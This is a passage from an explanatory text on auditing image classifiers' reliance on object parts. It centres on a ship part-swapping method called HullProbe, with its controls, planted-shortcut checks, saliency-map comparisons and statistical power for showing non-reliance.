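*HullProbe* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) measures partial reliance directly by swapping parts between photographs of ships. A ship's type depends mostly on its superstructure, the part above the hull, such as a bulk carrier's cranes or a container ship's stacks. Hulls are more alike, but a classifier might still learn which hulls tend to go with which types.

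Their method works as follows.

1. One network finds the ship's outline, and another, trained on 1,014 ships with hand-placed boundaries, separates hull from superstructure. Cutting the ship into thirds along its length gives six parts.
2. For each ship, the researchers choose four donor ships of other types with similar proportions, and two donors of the same type.
3. For each donor, they build all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of original and donor parts. They stretch each donor part to fit and trim it to the outline of the part it replaces.
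4. They run the frozen classifier on all 384 pictures. For each part, 32 pairs of combinations differ only in that part. The part's influence is the share of these pairs in which one picture gets the correct type and the other does not.
5. They subtract the influence measured with donors of the same type from the influence measured with donors of other types.

Step 5 is a matched control. The flips caused by swaps within a ship type show how much the classifier reacts to the editing itself and to ordinary differences between ships of that type.

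These are the influences for a classifier of 26 ship types, averaged over 277 ships.

| Part | Donor of another type | Donor of the same type | Corrected influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, forward | 0.137 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| Hull, middle | 0.211 | 0.139 | 0.072 |
| Hull, aft | 0.138 | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| Superstructure, forward | 0.150 | 0.107 | 0.043 |
| Superstructure, middle | 0.284 | 0.177 | 0.107 |
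| Superstructure, aft | 0.153 | 0.113 | 0.040 |

The average influence falls from 0.18 to 0.06 after the correction, so two-thirds of the raw figure was unrelated to the ship's type. The three hull parts together account for 46% of the corrected influence (95% confidence interval: 41% to 52%) and 45% of the raw influence. The correction therefore greatly lowers the estimate of how strongly the classifier relies on a part, but here it hardly changes how the influence divides between hull and superstructure.

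The subtraction may also remove some real reliance. If a classifier responds to rust, and every ship type includes both rusty and clean hulls, swaps within a type will flip about as many predictions as swaps between types. The corrected influence of rust would then be close to zero, even though changing the rust changes the output.

In an earlier study, *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of control for backgrounds. They cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. A ResNet-50 recognised 96.2% of the original pictures, 82.3% of those with a background from the same class, and 76.3% of those with a background from a random class. Comparing the two pasted versions puts the effect of changing the background's class at 6.0 points, whereas comparing the random backgrounds with the originals would put it at 19.9.

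Xiao and colleagues also report that classifiers need the background for about 35% of individual pictures. They counted pictures that a classifier got right with the original background but wrong with a random one. That count includes errors caused by cutting and pasting, so 35% is probably too high.

### A large share of influence that rarely wins

The hull has 46% of the influence, but it decides a ship's type far less often than the superstructure does. Mohammad and Younis tested this with 476 conflicts, each combining a ship's own superstructure with the whole hull of a different type of ship. The classifier gave the superstructure's type 73% of the time, the hull's type 4.8% of the time, and a third type in the remaining cases.

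These figures are compatible with a large hull share, as the 60–40 example shows. Mohammad and Younis conclude that changing the hull mostly weakens the classifier's confidence. That understates the effect a little, because the classifier no longer identified 27% of the conflict pictures correctly. The hull also seems to carry some information about the type, because more pictures received the hull's type than the 1% or so expected if the errors had fallen evenly on the other 25 types. Some of the excess could come from the choice of donors, since ships with similar proportions may be easy to confuse anyway.

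The contrast also arises because the influence averages over all 64 combinations, 42 of which replace at least three of the six parts. For each part, only one of the 32 comparisons begins with the intact photograph. Testing so many combinations can reveal redundant parts that single swaps would miss, but most of the result comes from composite ships that will never appear in real photographs. An auditor interested in ordinary photographs should also report the effects of single swaps.

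For 44% of the ships, replacing one part with that of at least one donor changed the correct answer, while 8% kept the correct answer under every combination. These are worst-case figures that depend on how many donors the auditor tries. On a common set of ships, increasing the donors from four to eight raised the share that flipped after one swap from 45% to 52%.

The 64 combinations are also enough to calculate interactions exactly for a given set of donors. The effects of single parts account for 63% of the variation in the classifier's accuracy, and adding pairwise interactions raises this to 80%. Mohammad and Younis describe the response as largely additive. But in the earlier example where either a ruler or ink is enough, single-cue effects account for 67% of the variation even though the two cues can fully replace each other, so a response with a figure of 63% could still involve a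 lot of redundancy.

### Shortcuts planted in the hull

To check the method, Mohammad and Younis planted a shortcut whose location they knew. They trained networks on a two-class task in which the superstructure defined the label, and grafted one of two fixed hulls onto each ship so that the hull agreed with the label 90% of the time. They then measured how often swapping one hull for the other flipped a correct prediction. Networks trained with five different methods relied on the hull to different degrees.

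| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.197 | 0.563 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 0.244 | 0.504 |
| Retraining with extra weight on earlier mistakes | 0.250 | 0.529 |
| Minimising the worst group's loss | 0.471 | 0.269 |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 0.653 | 0.123 |

The flip rate and worst-group accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across 45 configurations, which combined three pairs of hulls, five training methods and three random starts.

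The close agreement between the flip rate and performance on the groups where the shortcut fails shows that the swapping works, but it is weaker support than it looks because the two measures partly count the same errors. Giving a ship the other planted hull turns a picture in which hull and label agree into one in which they disagree, and those groups are made up of such pictures. A network that follows the hull will therefore flip after the swap and also do badly on those groups. The test also used the uncorrected flip rate, so it doesn't validate the same-type subtraction or the 46% hull share.

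The networks might also have memorised the two planted hulls. Mohammad and Younis checked this for one pair by swapping in a third hull that the networks had never seen. With this hull, flips fell from 23% under ordinary training to 12% after last-layer retraining. When they exchanged the two planted hulls, flips fell from 79% to 8%. Flips fell in both tests, but many of the original flips seem to be responses to those particular hulls.

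They obtained graded results on photographs of cars by planting colour cues instead of swapping parts. Under ordinary training, changing the cue flipped 82% of predictions when it covered all the painted parts, 30% when it was in the background, and 5% when it was a small watermark. The order is right, but the three cues differ in size, position and correlation with the label. A cleaner test is to vary how often a single cue appears, as Rane and colleagues did with the lens and Tokas and colleagues with the planted block.

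Saliency maps were much worse at showing differences in reliance. Mohammad and Younis computed three kinds of map (Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and RISE) for a version of the ship task in which the hull's colour was the shortcut, and measured the share of highlighting that fell on the hull. Across the five training methods, this share varied by at most 0.05, while the flip rate fell from 0.39 to 0.12. With Grad-CAM, the hull's share was 0.34 after ordinary training and 0.31 after last-layer retraining.

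One reason is that a region's share of the highlighting can stay constant while the effect of the whole region shrinks. The maps were still useful for locating the shortcut, since the hull covers 12% of the picture and two of the three maps put well over 12% of their highlighting on it. But an auditor who used them to check whether retraining had worked would have seen almost no change.

### What swapping parts can't measure

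HullProbe never changes a ship's outline, because each donor part has to fit the exact shape of the part it replaces. A classifier that recognises ships by the outline of a part, such as a tanker's hull or a crane, could therefore keep relying on that outline throughout the test. If classifiers use the outline of the superstructure more than that of the hull, which seems plausible for ships, the 46% figure overstates the hull's share.

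The parts are also broad, so swapping a hull changes its colour, texture, markings and wear all at once. To find out which of these matters, the auditor would need narrower edits, such as repainting the hull.

The result depends on where the boundary between hull and superstructure is drawn. Replacing the network's boundaries with human ones changed the hull share by only −0.009 (confidence interval −0.041 to 0.023). Shifting every boundary by three pixels had a larger effect, lowering the share by 0.05 in one direction and raising it by 0.10 in the other. A segmenter with a consistent bias could therefore distort the result more than one that makes scattered errors.

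The same-type control assumes that swaps within a type and between types leave equally disruptive traces. Mohammad and Younis tested this by using random donors instead of well-matched ones. The corrected hull share was 0.52 with random donors and 0.51 with matched ones. The small difference is reassuring, but hulls from different types might still fit badly in a way that affects the classifier's prediction of type.

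The method suits few other objects, because they must be rigid, photographed from a consistent angle, and divisible into a few parts that correspond across examples. Side views of cars qualified, but animals and people generally would not. The number of combinations also doubles with each added part, so eight parts would require 1,536 pictures per original with the same six donors. The method also cannot show that relying on the hull is a mistake, since some ship types may have distinctive hulls.

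### Showing that a classifier does not use a concept

A low score can mean that the classifier ignores the concept, that the edits failed, or that the sample was too small. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't by itself rule out the last two.

The auditor first needs to measure the score that the method produces without reliance, by testing a known null, a cue that the classifier can't have learned to use, in the same way as the real concept. For ships, Mohammad and Younis used a watermark too small for the network to learn, and changing it still flipped 8% of predictions under ordinary training. In their test on cars, wheels are a natural comparison because they are much the same across car models, and their corrected influence was −0.02. An influence of 0.02 for another car part would therefore be hard to distinguish from zero.

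The method also has to detect reliance when it is present. A dose-response check tests this by planting a cue at increasing rates, or giving it increasing weight in a simulated classifier, and checking that the score rises. The check also shows the weakest dose that reliably raises the score. The method would miss a real concept with less influence than that.

A confidence interval shows how much reliance is still consistent with the data. If none of 100 predictions flips, the true flip rate could be as high as 3% at the usual 95% level. If none of 20 flips, it could be as high as 14%. To claim that reliance is negligible, an auditor should decide beforehand what size of effect would matter, and the whole interval should lie below it. The cue pairing "always" with "never" that Ravuru and Srivastava tested does not meet this standard, because its estimated effect was large and the sample was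 only 27 rewrites.

The smallest detectable effect is the size that a study would have a good chance of finding, usually 80%. For an average over n edited pictures, it is roughly

2.8 × SD / √n

where SD is the standard deviation of the effect across pictures. If the SD is 0.2, an auditor needs about 784 pictures to detect an average effect of 0.02, while 100 pictures are enough only for effects of about 0.06. The calculation should use the measure that the auditor plans to report. A study large enough to detect a signed effect may still miss a small difference in flip rates.

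Mohammad and Younis use this figure to support their most practical claim, that common methods for removing spurious correlations did not reduce reliance on hulls in the original 26-type task. They tested five methods that don't need group labels, with three training runs each. The hull share was 0.394 after ordinary training, and these methods raised it by 0.002 to 0.022. A sixth method, which put ships on random backgrounds during training, raised it by 0.069, perhaps because the network then depended more on the ship itself.

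They estimate that the comparison could detect changes as small as about 0.04, so it could have missed a method that cut the hull share by almost a tenth. But 0.04 is an overall figure. With three runs, the smallest detectable change is about 3.1 times the standard deviation between runs, or nearly 0.06 for three of the five methods. Ten runs would lower that to about 0.02.

The share could also stay the same while the total fell, but the total absolute influence of all six parts changed little compared with the variation between runs. The largest fall among the five methods was 0.059, from a total of 1.063, with a standard deviation of 0.058.

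Before concluding that a classifier doesn't use a concept, an auditor also has to test for redundant cues. If the classifier can use either rulers or ink, removing rulers from pictures that also have ink will show no effect, however many pictures the auditor uses. The auditor has to remove rulers from pictures without ink as well, and do the same for any other cue that might take the ruler's place.
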